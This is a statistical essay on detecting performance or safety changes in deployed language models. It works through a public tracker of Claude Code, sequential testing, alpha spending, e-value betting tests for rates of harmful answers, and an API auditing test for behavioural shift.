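In late January 2026, the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4 percentage points over the previous month. Secondhand reports give a baseline of 58 percent and a pass rate of 54 percent over 655 runs. Programmers argued about the drop on the forum Hacker News, in a thread reproduced on frontpage.

If the baseline is exactly 58 percent, the standard error is 1.93 points and the drop is 2.07 standard errors (p = 0.038). But if Marginlab estimated the baseline from another 655 runs, the standard error of the difference is 2.74 points and the drop is 1.46 standard errors (p = 0.14). In that case, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 9.4 points to a rise of 1.4.

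A commenter called crazygringo objected in the thread that, judging by the charts, Marginlab seemed to be checking whether the new rate fell outside an interval around the old one, which ignores the uncertainty in one of the two rates. Another commenter asked why the chart began on January 8, well after the release of the model, Claude Opus 4.5, and whether that had been an unusually good day. If Marginlab had used an unusually good period as its baseline, later results would tend to fall below it even if Claude never changed. Somebody replied that testing may have started then, which seems more likely.

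Detecting a fall from 58 to 54 percent with 80 percent power takes about 1,200 runs if the baseline rate is known exactly, or 24 days at Marginlab's pace. If both rates are uncertain, it takes about 2,400 runs before the change and 2,400 after it, or 48 days before and 48 days after.

One of the creators of SWE-bench, who posts as ofirpress, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times each day. That would be 1,500 to 3,000 runs a day, enough to detect a 4-point drop within a day against an exact baseline. At Marginlab's prices, it would cost between $3,000 and $9,000 a day.

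Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, then reported in the thread that the team had released a faulty change to Claude Code's harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, on January 26 and withdrawn it on January 28. He didn't say how much harm it had done. When asked, he said that Anthropic does test for such faults internally, but that harnesses are hard to evaluate because people use them for so many different tasks. The team had since added tests for this fault.

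The dates make it doubtful that the tracker had caught the fault. A 4-point shortfall over 655 runs is about 26 extra failures. The fault was present for at most three daily tests, or 150 runs, so it would have had to lower the pass rate on those days by about 17 points to cause all 26. A drop that large would cross the daily threshold about 70 percent of the time, so it should have shown up on the daily chart as well. A milder fault could explain part of the decline, with chance or some other change accounting for the rest.

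### The same 50 tasks every day

Marginlab models its runs as independent coin flips. Repeating 50 tasks makes the runs dependent, but whether this weakens the alert depends on what the alert is meant to show.

Suppose we want to estimate how often Claude solves tasks of this kind in general. Each task comes up about 13 times in the 655 runs. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 12 × 0.5 = 7, so the 655 runs provide about as much information as single runs of 94 different tasks. The estimate of 54 percent is then much less precise than it would be if all 655 runs were independent.

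If the only question is whether Claude has become worse at these 50 tasks, repeating them helps, because each task's results can be compared across the two months. With the same correlation of 0.5, the variance is half of what the coin-flip formula gives, so the drop is 2.07 standard errors instead of 1.46. The alert would then be significant, even with an uncertain baseline.

A change measured on 50 tasks may not apply to other tasks. If two of the tasks went from always solved to never solved, they would produce the whole 4-point drop while the other 48 stayed the same. Running the 50 tasks more often would make such a drop more certain but no more relevant to someone working on a different kind of program. This is a good reason to follow the advice to use 300 tasks, even for a team that can't afford more runs.

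Runs on the same day may also share a busy server or a bad release, which would make their results correlated and weaken the alert. With 50 runs a day, a correlation of only 0.02 gives a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.02, or about 2, which cancels the gain from repeating the tasks.

The SWE-bench creator mentioned overloaded servers as a source of random variation, and several people objected that this was what they wanted the tracker to measure. Both sides have a point, because someone looking for a change in the model should average over busy and quiet hours, while a customer who gets worse answers every afternoon wants the tracker to show that. Some commenters suspected that Anthropic serves a cheaper-to-run version of Claude when demand is high, which the company denies. One test a day can't settle the matter, since a test that always runs at a quiet hour would miss any such switch.

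### Nominal in April

The best argument for the tracker is that users' impressions are unreliable. A commenter who runs a consumer product based on a language model described announcing improvements before they had reached users. People immediately wrote in to praise the return of the "missing" performance. Others in the thread pointed out that people are bad at recognizing randomness, and that accusations against Anthropic can't be checked unless somebody runs the same test regularly. A noisy public measurement is better than none, as long as people know how noisy it is.

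They also need to know this when the tracker shows no problem. On April 6, 2026, StanAngeloff wrote in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that Claude's work had declined and that the tracker was "reporting Nominal". Anthropic later confirmed that two faults were active that day.

Marginlab was unlikely to detect either problem. Its tasks would not normally trigger the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning in resumed sessions. The lower default reasoning effort dated from March 4, so any baseline that Marginlab calculated from later runs already included it. A tracker can stop showing a lasting decline in this way even if performance never recovers. Even against an exact baseline from before March 4, 1,400 runs have a minimum detectable effect of 3.7 points. The nominal reading was therefore weak evidence against the users' complaints.

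### Why each look adds false alarms

Testing every day also creates more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose Claude has not changed. If a team finds no significant difference, collects more runs and tests again, the second test will sometimes show a significant difference by chance. Later results can't undo an alarm the team has already acted on, so the probability of at least one false alarm can only grow as the team keeps testing.

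In 1969, Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated how much repeated checking raises the chance of a false alarm. Their figures apply when a team checks at evenly spaced intervals and each check includes all the data collected so far.

| Looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The figure for five looks is lower than the 23 percent for five independent tests because each look reuses the earlier data, so a result that was far from significant at one look will probably not be significant at the next.

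Two simulations agree with these numbers. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a study with 100 looks and got false alarms 37.6 percent of the time. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, simulated surveys in which respondents chose at random between two hypothetical political candidates, so no feature of a candidate had any effect. They tested for an effect after 100 respondents and then after every 10 more, up to 2,500. About 35 percent of the surveys produced a false alarm when the test covered a single feature, and 38 percent did when it covered three features jointly.

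Molitor and colleagues looked at their data 241 times, more than twice as many times as Patra and Jha, but had slightly fewer false alarms for a single feature. Once looks are frequent, their number matters less than how much the data grow between the first and the last. For example, looks after 2,490 and 2,500 respondents use almost the same data. The data grew 25-fold in the candidate survey, but they grow 100-fold over 100 evenly spaced looks.

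Doublings are the natural unit here. When the amount of data doubles, half of it is new. If z₁ is the result from the old half, in standard errors, and z₂ the result from the new half alone, the combined result is

z = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

When the data double, the new half has as much influence as everything before it, so each doubling brings a substantial new chance of a false alarm. With frequent looks and a cutoff of 1.96, about 9 percent of the tests that have not yet given a false alarm will do so before the data double again. The share of tests without a false alarm is therefore multiplied by about 0.91 with each doubling. That share tends to zero, so anyone who keeps looking will eventually get a false alarm.

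Reaching 95 percent takes more than 30 doublings, or billions of times the original data, so no real study gets close to certainty. The damage that matters comes early, when the data can double several times in a few days.

Stopping at the first significant result also exaggerates the effect, just as selecting significant results from small studies does. After three days of Marginlab's test, or 150 runs, an observed drop must be at least 8 points to be significant. A team that stops on the third day will therefore report a decline of at least 8 points, even if the true decline is one point or zero.

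### Overlapping months

Armitage's figures assume that the data keep accumulating from a fixed start. The tracker's windows move forward instead, and old runs drop out.

The daily windows don't overlap, so their results are close to independent. Over 30 days without any change in Claude, the test would produce 1.5 false alarms on average, with a 79 percent chance of at least one. A commenter suggested correcting for multiple comparisons. Dividing alpha by 30 would raise the daily threshold from about 14 points to 22, and the test would then be useful only for detecting very large drops.

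A 30-day window that moves forward each day shares 29 of its 30 days with the previous one, so consecutive results have a correlation of 0.97. If Claude never changed and the baseline were exact, the monthly result would still be significant on 5 percent of days, or about 18 days a year. Because of the overlap, these days would come in a few long runs.

Such a run does not confirm the first alert, because the windows overlap. When an alert is still there a week later, the two windows have 23 days in common, so the seven later results are not seven independent tests. To check an alert properly, Marginlab would have to wait until a full month of new runs had replaced the old ones, or run an extra test.

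The overlap also reduces the number of separate chances for a false alarm, but the risk is still high. Checking only twelve separate months would give a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Checking the moving window every day raises that to between 80 and 90 percent, according to a standard approximation.

### Testing until the problem goes away

Choosing when to stop based on the results can also hide a real decline. Suppose an update lowers Claude's pass rate from 58 to 54 percent, and a team runs 2,400 tasks on each version, which gives 80 percent power. The team still has a 20 percent chance of finding no significant drop and releasing the update.

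If the drop is significant, someone who wants to release the update may blame a busy server and ask for a new test. That could even be a reasonable suspicion. But if the team discards the old results, repeats the test until the drop is no longer significant and then releases, it gives a bad update several chances to pass:

| Tests allowed | Chance of releasing the worse version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
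| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |

Each test has 80 percent power, but if the team is allowed five tests, the whole procedure detects the decline only a third of the time. The team's final report would still describe a large, well-powered test that found no significant difference.

Adding the new results to the old ones nearly eliminates this problem. After a second round, the team would have 4,800 tasks per version and 98 percent power, and a decline that was significant after the first round would rarely stop being significant. The chance of releasing the worse version would stay at about 20 percent.

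Combining the data doesn't help a team that looks too early, though. After 100 tasks per version, a 4-point decline shows up as statistically significant about 8 percent of the time. If the team releases the update at the first result that isn't significant, more than nine times in ten it will do so after those 100 tasks, without running the other 2,300.

A non-inferiority test would prevent such a release, but checking the results repeatedly raises that test's error rate too. If the true decline equals the margin, a 95 percent interval will wrongly include only smaller declines 2.5 percent of the time. With five checks, the chance of at least one such error is about 7 percent. An organization that uses one test to detect harm and another to establish safety has to correct both for repeated checking.

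### Planning the looks in advance

Medical researchers have long faced this problem, because it is unethical to continue a trial once one treatment is clearly worse. They use group-sequential designs, which fix the number of looks in advance and raise the cutoff at each look so that the overall false alarm rate stays at 5 percent.

Stuart Pocock proposed using the same cutoff at every look, set higher than the usual 1.96. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a cutoff that starts very high and falls almost to 1.96 by the last look. The table gives the cutoffs in standard errors for five evenly spaced looks, with an overall two-sided alpha of 0.05.

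| Look | Unadjusted | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

If the trial runs to the end, Pocock's design needs about 23 percent more data than a single test at 80 percent power, and O'Brien and Fleming's needs 3 percent more. Detecting a fall from 58 to 54 percent against an exact baseline takes 1,200 runs with a single test, up to about 1,480 with Pocock's design, and up to about 1,240 with O'Brien and Fleming's.

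In return, the team may stop early. Under Pocock's design, it would stop at the first look if the observed drop were at least 7 points, while O'Brien and Fleming's design would require 14. O'Brien and Fleming's is popular in medicine, where researchers are reluctant to end a trial on little data. For a model already in use, Pocock's seems the better choice when the main worry is a severe fault, because the team should not have to wait until the second or third look to detect a fault that lowers the pass rate by 10 points.

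Both designs require the team to know in advance how many times it will look. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed this requirement with a method called alpha spending. The team chooses a function α(t) that gives the total false-alarm probability allowed by the time it has collected a fraction t of the planned data. It starts at zero and reaches 0.05 at t = 1. At each look, the team sets the cutoff so that the probability of a first false alarm at that look equals the increase in α(t) since the previous look.

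With the function α(t) = 0.05t, the team may spend 1 percent on a look after a fifth of the data, which gives a cutoff of 2.58. If it next looks at the halfway point, it may spend another 1.5 percent. Another function closely reproduces the O'Brien–Fleming cutoffs by spending less than 0.1 percent in the first two-fifths of the trial and over half the budget in the last fifth. The team can look more or less often than planned, but it must not add a look in response to interesting results.

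### Monitoring without an end date

Alpha spending depends on t, the fraction of the planned data collected so far, and Marginlab has no planned total. Marginlab could declare that a trial lasts one year, but by the end of the year it would have used up its 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and Claude Code would still be changing. If it started again with a new 5 percent every year, false alarms would keep coming. Continuing with Pocock's cutoff of 2.41 beyond the fifth look fails too, because the test statistic will eventually cross any fixed cutoff by chance.

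A team could make the budget last forever by using half of what remains each month. If it tested 1,400 new runs each month against an exact baseline, it would need an observed drop of about 3.0 points in the first month. By the twelfth month, its alpha would be about 0.001 percent and it would need a drop of 5.8 points. A more gradual schedule, which uses an amount proportional to 1/k² in month k, lowers the twelfth-month requirement to 4.9 points. Either way, the test becomes less sensitive over time, even though later faults are just as harmful.

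No spending function addresses another difference between drug trials and deployed models, which is when the effect begins. In a trial, researchers usually expect the treatment to have an effect from the beginning, so all the data bear on it. A deployed model may work well for six months and then get worse. If its pass rate falls by 4 points in the seventh month, the average over all seven months falls by less than 0.6 points. Moving windows avoid this dilution but produce more false alarms.

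Tests based on e-values solve the first problem, the missing end date, with a cutoff that rises slowly as the data accumulate. In the simulation by Molitor and colleagues, such a test kept the false alarm rate below 5 percent through all 241 looks. The version Patra and Jha tried gave false alarms in 2.2 percent of studies with 100 looks.

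## A harmful answer that may have risen from 1 to 2 percent: testing with e-values

Suppose a company knows from years of data that its model gives a harmful answer to 1 percent of medical questions, and it fears that an update has raised the rate to 2 percent. Testers score new answers as they arrive. They want to check the total after every answer and can't say in advance when they will stop, so a test based on e-values suits them, unlike a fixed sample size or alpha spending.

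### A bet against the old rate

The testers start with one unit of imaginary money and bet 1/99 of their current wealth on each new answer being harmful. If the rate is 1 percent, fair odds pay 100 times the stake for a harmful answer and nothing for a harmless one. A harmless answer therefore leaves them with 98/99 of their wealth. A harmful answer pays them 100/99 of their wealth, which together with the 98/99 they held back doubles it. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (Baas, ter Schure and van Rosmalen, 2026) uses the same game to explain cancer trials in which each patient either responds to a treatment or doesn't.

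The wealth is also a likelihood ratio. A harmful answer is twice as likely at a rate of 2 percent as at 1 percent, and a harmless answer is 0.98/0.99 times as likely, which is the same 98/99. After n answers, h of them harmful,

wealth = 2^h × (0.98/0.99)^(n − h)

The e-value is how many times more probable the results are if the rate of harmful answers is 2 percent than if it is 1 percent. The testers raise an alarm when it reaches 20. At a rate of 1 percent, 500 answers should include about five harmful ones.

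| Harmful answers in 500 | Wealth | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 0.031 |
| 11 | 14 | 0.013 |
| 12 | 29 | 0.005 |

The p-values are valid only for testers who planned to stop at 500 answers and look once. Those testers need 10 harmful answers to report a rise, while the bettors need 12. But the bettors can look after every answer and continue past the 500th.

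### Why false alarms stay at or below 5 percent

If the rate really is 1 percent, the expected multiplier for each answer is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1

so the bettors expect neither to gain nor to lose. At any lower rate they expect to lose. The same bet therefore tests the broader hypothesis that the rate is at most 1 percent, a property that Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, establish for a wide class of one-sided tests.

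An e-value is a nonnegative quantity, calculated from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One example is the wealth after exactly 500 answers. An e-process is a running quantity, such as the wealth updated after each answer, that is an e-value whenever the testers stop, even if they stop because of the results so far.

The limit on false alarms comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose the rate is at most 1 percent and the testers stop betting once their wealth reaches 20.

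1. Each bet has an expected multiplier of at most 1, whatever happened before it. Not betting has a multiplier of exactly 1. The expected wealth after any number of answers is therefore at most 1.
2. Let A be the probability that the wealth has reached 20 by then. In those cases the testers hold at least 20, and in all other cases they hold at least zero, because they never stake more than they have. The expected wealth is therefore at least 20 × A.
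3. Since 20 × A is at most 1, A is at most 1/20.
4. This holds after a thousand answers and after a billion, so the chance that a false alarm ever occurs is at most 5 percent.

The same argument gives a limit of α for an alarm at 1/α. Nothing in it depends on how often the testers look.

In this example, the true chance of a false alarm is closer to 4 percent. The wealth can only cross 20 by doubling, so it usually lands somewhat above 20, and the inequality does not account for the excess.

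If the model has not changed, the testers' wealth typically halves about every 220 answers. Its expected value stays at 1 only because a few lucky sequences of answers produce extremely large wealth. Ville's inequality limits how common those sequences can be.

E-values are also easy to combine by multiplication. If one team stops at an e-value of 7 and a second team gets 4 from new answers, the combined e-value is 28. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2024) shows that this works even if the second team decided to run its test, and chose its bet, only after seeing the first result. The answers must be new because multiplying two e-values from the same answers would count the evidence twice.

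### Wald's test and Shafer's bets

The statistician Abraham Wald used this likelihood ratio in the 1940s, before the term e-value existed, in the sequential probability ratio test. In Wald's test, testers conclude that the rate has risen if the ratio reaches an upper limit, such as 20, and that it hasn't if the ratio falls to a lower limit, such as 0.05. Otherwise, they keep sampling.

With those limits, the test for a rise from 1 to 2 percent takes about 750 answers on average if the rate is 2 percent and about 880 if it is 1 percent. A test with a fixed sample size and both error rates at 5 percent takes about 1,550. Ramdas and Wang found a similar reduction when they simulated a coin that lands heads either 50 or 60 percent of the time. The best fixed-size test needed 280 flips, while Wald's test needed about 138 for the fair coin and 139 for the biased one. Wald's test needs fewer flips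 because it can stop once the evidence is clear, which usually happens early.

Wald wanted a rule for reaching a decision, while Shafer's *Testing by betting* measures evidence by how much a tester's money grows. The tester buys a payoff at its expected value under the hypothesis, and the larger the factor by which the money is multiplied, the stronger the evidence against the hypothesis. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and that a factor of 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. On this reading, the e-value of 7 from 10 harmful answers is a reason to keep testing but not to raise an alarm. It doesn't mean the odds are 7 to 1 that the model has changed, because those odds also depend on how plausible a change was beforehand.

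### How long an alarm takes

Multiplying wealth means adding logarithms, so the average change in the logarithm determines how fast the wealth grows. At a true rate of 2 percent, this change is

D = 0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.00391

per answer. D is the relative entropy between the two rates, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much evidence an average answer provides against 1 percent when the truth is 2 percent. An alarm requires the logarithm of the wealth to climb from zero to ln 20, or 3.00, so the expected number of answers is about

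ln(1/α) / D = 3.00 / 0.00391 = 765

The overshoot past 20 adds about 60, for an average of roughly 830.

No other test can do much better. In *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove that every test that keeps the false-alarm probability at or below α and is certain to eventually detect a real rise needs at least ln(1/α)/D answers on average to detect it. The bound assumes that the answers are independent and the rate is constant.

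Raising the alarm level from 20 to 1,000 cuts the limit on false alarms from 5 percent to 0.1 percent. This adds only about 1,000 answers, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the level. Small differences still take many answers to detect. When two rates are close, D is approximately δ²/(2p(1 − p)), so halving the difference quadruples the number of answers. If the true rate is 1.1 percent and the testers bet accordingly, D is 0.0000489 and an alarm at level 20 takes about 61,000 answers.

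With a known base rate, a one-sided test with a fixed sample size needs about 790 answers to detect a rise from 1 to 2 percent with 80 percent power, according to the normal approximation. An exact calculation gives about 850. The e-value test seems to need about as many on average, but that average includes every run, even the slow ones that would count as misses in a fixed-size test.

Stopping times vary widely. A test can raise an alarm after only 51 answers if five of them are harmful. Half of all tests raise one within about 600 answers, but one in five takes more than 1,200 and one in twenty more than 2,250. This long tail arises because the e-value falls when a test happens to begin with few harmful answers, and it has to recover before it can reach the alarm level. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that the average stopping time grows with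 the logarithm of the alarm level, while the spread grows only with the square root of that logarithm. Stricter tests therefore take longer, but their stopping times vary less relative to the average.

Testers who can't run very long tests can set a maximum number of answers. If they give up after 1,200, the test has about 80 percent power and uses about 670 answers on average. That average is about a fifth lower than the number the exact fixed test needs, and the maximum is about two-fifths higher. Grünwald and colleagues found nearly the same ratios for measurements that follow a bell curve.

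### A bet that is too large

The bet assumes a rate of 2 percent. If the true rate is 1.2 percent, the average change in the logarithm is

0.012 × ln 2 + 0.988 × ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.0017

so the wealth typically shrinks, although the rate has risen by a fifth. The test has roughly an 80 percent chance of never raising an alarm, however many answers the testers score. The break-even rate is about 1.44 percent.

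The bettors lose even though each bet is favorable. At a rate of 1.2 percent, the expected multiplier per answer is 1.002, so the expected wealth after 5,000 answers is about 24,000, but the typical wealth is about 0.0002. A gambler with a small advantage who stakes too much at a time goes broke in the same way, because the winning streaks that raise the average almost never happen.

The table gives the average number of answers before an alarm, leaving out the overshoot.

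| True rate | Bet sized for 2% | Bet sized for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | wealth shrinks | 61,000 |
| 1.2% | wealth shrinks | 15,800 |
| 1.5% | 7,500 | 2,700 |
| 2% | 765 | 765 |
| 3% | 270 | 230 |

Overestimating the new rate delays detection much more than underestimating it. If the true rate is 3 percent, a bet sized for 2 percent takes less than a fifth longer than the best bet. Testers should therefore size the bet for the smallest rise they would want to know about, which is also the difference they would enter in the ordinary sample-size formula.

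### Spreading the bet and adjusting it

Testers who don't know how large a rise to expect can split their money, for example by putting a fifth on each of the five rates in the table, and let each part grow or shrink separately. The total is still an e-process, because an average of e-values is an e-value. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, a survey by Ramdas, Grünwald, Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer, points out that this holds even when all the e-values come from the same data, provided the testers choose the weights beforehand.

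If the true rate is one of the five, the part bet on it starts at 0.2 and, in the worst case, has to reach 20 by itself, a hundredfold increase. That takes ln 100/ln 20 = 1.54 times as many answers as the ideal bet. Not counting the overshoot, an alarm would take at most about 1,180 answers on average at 2 percent and 24,300 at 1.2 percent, where the single bet would probably never raise an alarm. Needing up to 54 percent more answers seems worthwhile for this protection unless the testers are very sure of the size of the rise.

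They can also adjust the bet as they learn. Before each answer, they estimate the rate from the previous answers, for instance as

q = (harmful answers so far + ½) / (answers so far + 1)

and multiply their wealth by q/0.01 if the next answer is harmful and by (1 − q)/0.99 if it is harmless. The expected multiplier at a rate of 1 percent is still 1, whatever q is, as long as the testers set q before they see the answer. Ramdas and Wang show that, under fairly general conditions, adaptive bets eventually grow at the same rate per answer as a bet made with knowledge of the truth.

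Before that happens, they can lose a lot of money. The formula above starts with q at one half, so a harmless first answer destroys almost half the money. After 500 answers with 12 harmful ones, the adaptive bettor has 1.2 units, compared with 29 for the bettor who guessed 2 percent. The adaptive bettor needs roughly 1,600 answers to raise an alarm at a true rate of 2 percent and 180,000 at 1.1 percent, two to three times as many as the ideal bet needs. Starting from a more plausible estimate than one half avoids much of this loss.

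In this version, the testers also win money if the rate falls, so it tests whether the rate is exactly 1 percent. To test only for a rise, they don't bet whenever q is below 1 percent.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that no test can match the ideal bet for every possible rise, however small. As the true rate approaches the null, the number of answers needed must grow at least on the order of (1/D) ln ln(1/D), rather than 1/D. The extra factor, ln ln(1/D), grows extremely slowly, so in practice the choice of bet matters much more.

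### An interval that holds at every look

An alarm shows that the rate exceeds 1 percent but not how high it is. To estimate the rate, testers can run a separate e-process against every possible rate and discard each rate whose e-process has reached 20. The remaining rates form an interval, and the intervals from successive answers form a confidence sequence. By Ville's inequality, the e-process against the true rate has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so with at least 95 percent probability every interval contains the true rate. An ordinary 95 percent interval is valid only at a single sample size planned in advance.

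With the adaptive bet, 12 harmful answers in 500 give a confidence sequence that runs from 0.7 to 5.7 percent at that point. The ordinary Wilson interval for the same data runs from 1.4 to 4.1 percent. If harmful answers continued at the same rate, the confidence sequence would narrow to between 1.7 and 3.3 percent after 5,000 answers.

The interval after 500 answers still includes 1 percent, although the bet sized for 2 percent has already raised an alarm. Both results are valid. They differ because the confidence sequence has to work for every possible rate, while the bet is designed to detect only one. Testers who want to use both should decide in advance which one will trigger action.

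### No alarm is not evidence of safety

After 10 harmful answers in 500, the observed rate is the 2 percent that the company feared, but the wealth is only 7, which is too low to raise an alarm. Reporting that the test found no increase would be falsely reassuring. If the bet is too large, the test can fail to ever raise an alarm, and even with a well-chosen bet, it has about a 35 percent chance of raising none in the first 850 answers when the rate has doubled.

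To support a claim of safety, the testers need a second e-process, this time against the hypothesis that the rate is at least 2 percent. They now bet on harmless answers. Their wealth halves after each harmful answer and grows by a factor of 0.99/0.98 after each harmless one. At a rate of exactly 2 percent, the expected multiplier is

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × (0.99/0.98) = 0.01 + 0.99 = 1

and at higher rates it is lower. When this wealth reaches 20, the testers can report that the rate is below 2 percent, with at most a 5 percent chance of ever doing so wrongly.

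Showing that the rate is below 2 percent takes about 960 answers on average if the true rate is 1 percent. If no answer is harmful, it takes 296, about twice the 149 that a fixed test requires. After 10 harmful answers in 500, the wealth in this second test is 0.14, so the testers have not shown that the rate is below 2 percent. They have not shown that it is above 1 percent either.

With these bets, the second wealth is always 1 divided by the first, so it reaches 20 when the first falls to 0.05, which is Wald's lower limit. The testers can also size the two bets separately. At a true rate of 1.5 percent, the wealth from the reversed bet typically shrinks, but a bet sized for 1.5 percent would take about 4,300 answers to show that the rate is below 2 percent. Both processes may then reach 20, which would correctly show that the rate is between 1 and 2 percent.

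### Less power on a fixed budget

The most common complaint about e-values is that they are less powerful, and this is true of the bet described here when a company can score only 850 answers. With that many answers, the exact fixed test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 2 percent. The e-value test has a 65 percent chance if the testers check after every answer, and a 53 percent chance if they check only at the end. With a single check at the end, the e-value test needs about 1,500 answers to reach 80 percent power. Grünwald and colleagues likewise estimate that e-values need about twice as many observations when the sample size is fixed.

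Ramdas and Wang reply that the loss comes from the choice of e-value. Any test with a 5 percent false alarm rate can be written as an e-value that equals 20 if the test reports a difference and zero if it doesn't, and this e-value has the same power as the original test. But once it is zero, multiplying it by later evidence can't raise it, so collecting more data is useless. The bets in this example instead maximize the long-run growth of wealth, so they are better suited to testing without an end date than to testing with a deadline.

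Baas and colleagues design bets for a known maximum sample size and find that these outperform the growth-maximizing ones. They cite Taga and colleagues, who show that a bettor who is behind as the deadline approaches should stake more than usual, and one who is ahead should stake less. If the wealth reaches zero, the test can no longer succeed, so the testers should stop.

How e-values compare with group-sequential designs depends on the number of looks at the data. In a simulated trial with 20 evenly spaced looks, *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) reports 72.3 percent power for a betting test and 86.1 percent for a group-sequential design. With continuous checking, it reports 75 percent for e-values and only 10 percent for the group-sequential design. The first comparison is plausible, but the second understates what group-sequential designs can do. In large samples, a correctly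 calculated O'Brien–Fleming boundary for continuous checking lowers power only from 80 to about 78 percent. The better argument for e-values is that they need no planned maximum sample size.

*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) shows that testing with e-values is closely related to adaptive designs, which medical researchers have used for more than 30 years to change trials midway. Researchers using these designs track the conditional error, the false alarm rate they may still use in the rest of the trial. Brannath and Fischer prove that, until the test raises an alarm, the conditional error equals the e-process multiplied by alpha.

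With 10 harmful answers in 500, the testers' wealth is 7.1, so they may run one last ordinary test on new answers with a false alarm rate of 7.1 × 0.05, or 35 percent. If they choose 100 new answers, they can report a rise if at least two are harmful, which happens 26 percent of the time when the true rate of harmful answers is 1 percent and 60 percent of the time when it is 2 percent. If they had kept betting instead, two harmful answers would have been enough only if both came early in the batch. But they can't continue after the last test if it doesn't find a rise, because their wealth is then zero.

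Brannath and Fischer also note that e-value tests often leave part of the permitted false alarm rate unused, as this one does with its 4 percent, and that testers can sometimes improve them without giving anything up. In return, e-values can remain valid when researchers continue a study they had meant to end, or choose the alarm level after seeing the data.

Grünwald and colleagues see a "Tragedy of the Commons" in adopting e-values. If every researcher used them, science as a whole might need slightly less data, but each researcher would have to plan for more. The problem is less serious for a company monitoring its own model, because new answers keep arriving and a slow test only requires scoring more of them.

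### Different bettors, different evidence

The same 12 harmful answers give an e-value of 29 under one bet and 1.2 under another. P-values also depend on choices, such as the test statistic and the stopping plan, but those choices are more standardized. Someone could mislead readers by calculating many e-values and publishing the largest, because Ville's inequality doesn't apply to a bet chosen after the results are in. Grünwald (2025), in *E is the new P*, concedes that such "e-hacking" is possible, though harder than p-hacking. Testers can guard against it by recording the bet, or the rule for adjusting it, before they score the first answer.

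### What the bet assumes about the answers

E-values require that, under the null hypothesis, the chance that the next answer is harmful is at most 1 percent, given everything the testers have seen so far. The answers don't have to be independent, and the rate may vary from hour to hour as long as it never exceeds 1 percent.

Clustering can break this condition. Suppose 1 percent of all answers are harmful, but an answer that follows a harmful one in the same conversation is harmful 30 percent of the time. The expected multiplier for that next answer is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.99, or about 1.29. The bettors can then expect to make money even if the model hasn't changed, so the 5 percent limit no longer holds. One remedy is to score one randomly chosen answer from each conversation. Another is to treat each conversation as one observation and bet on whether it contains any harmful answer, which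 requires knowing how often conversations contained one before the update.

The test also assumes the old rate was exactly 1 percent. If that figure came from a small sample and the true rate was 1.2 percent both before and after the update, a suitable bet will eventually raise an alarm because the rate exceeds 1 percent, even though the update didn't change it.

Testers who don't know the old rate can bet on pairs of answers instead, one from each version of the model. Grünwald and colleagues show that a pair is informative, whereas no bet on a single answer can be both fair at every possible shared rate and profitable. The simplest bet uses only the pairs in which exactly one answer is harmful, as McNemar's test does. If the rates are really 1 and 2 percent and the answers in a pair are otherwise unrelated, the harmful answer comes from the new version in about two-thirds of those pairs.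 An alarm then takes about 1,740 pairs on average, or 3,480 answers, compared with 765 answers when the old rate is known.

These calculations assume that the rate rose before the testers began. If the model gets worse only after 5,000 answers, the bettors will have lost nearly everything by then, and at a rate of 2 percent they will need about 4,000 more answers to get back to one unit. To monitor for a change at an unknown time, testers therefore need a way to start new bets as answers come in.

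## Auditing whether the model behind an interface has changed

Most software that uses an AI model reaches it through an API, an interface that takes in prompts and returns answers. The company behind the API can modify or replace the model at any time, and its customers see only the answers. A regulator that certified a model last year has the same problem. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses it with a test based on betting on pairs of answers.

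### A neural network that places the bets

The auditor sends each prompt to both the old model and the current one. A scorer, such as a toxicity classifier, gives every answer a number between 0 and 1. If b is the old model's score and b′ the current model's, the auditor multiplies the wealth by the betting score

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where φ is a small neural network and ε is a tolerance for small changes. After each batch of prompts, the auditor retrains the network on all the scores so far, looking for the φ that would have made the wealth grow fastest. The alarm again comes when the wealth reaches 1/α.

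Suppose first that ε is zero. If the two models' scores have the same distribution, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, whatever φ is, so the expected multiplier is 1. Because the network bets only on answers it has not yet seen, the wealth is an e-process, and Ville's inequality limits false alarms to 5 percent. If the scores' distributions differ in a way the network can learn, the wealth tends to grow. This can happen even when average toxicity stays the same, for example if a model starts giving both more bland answers and more offensive ones.

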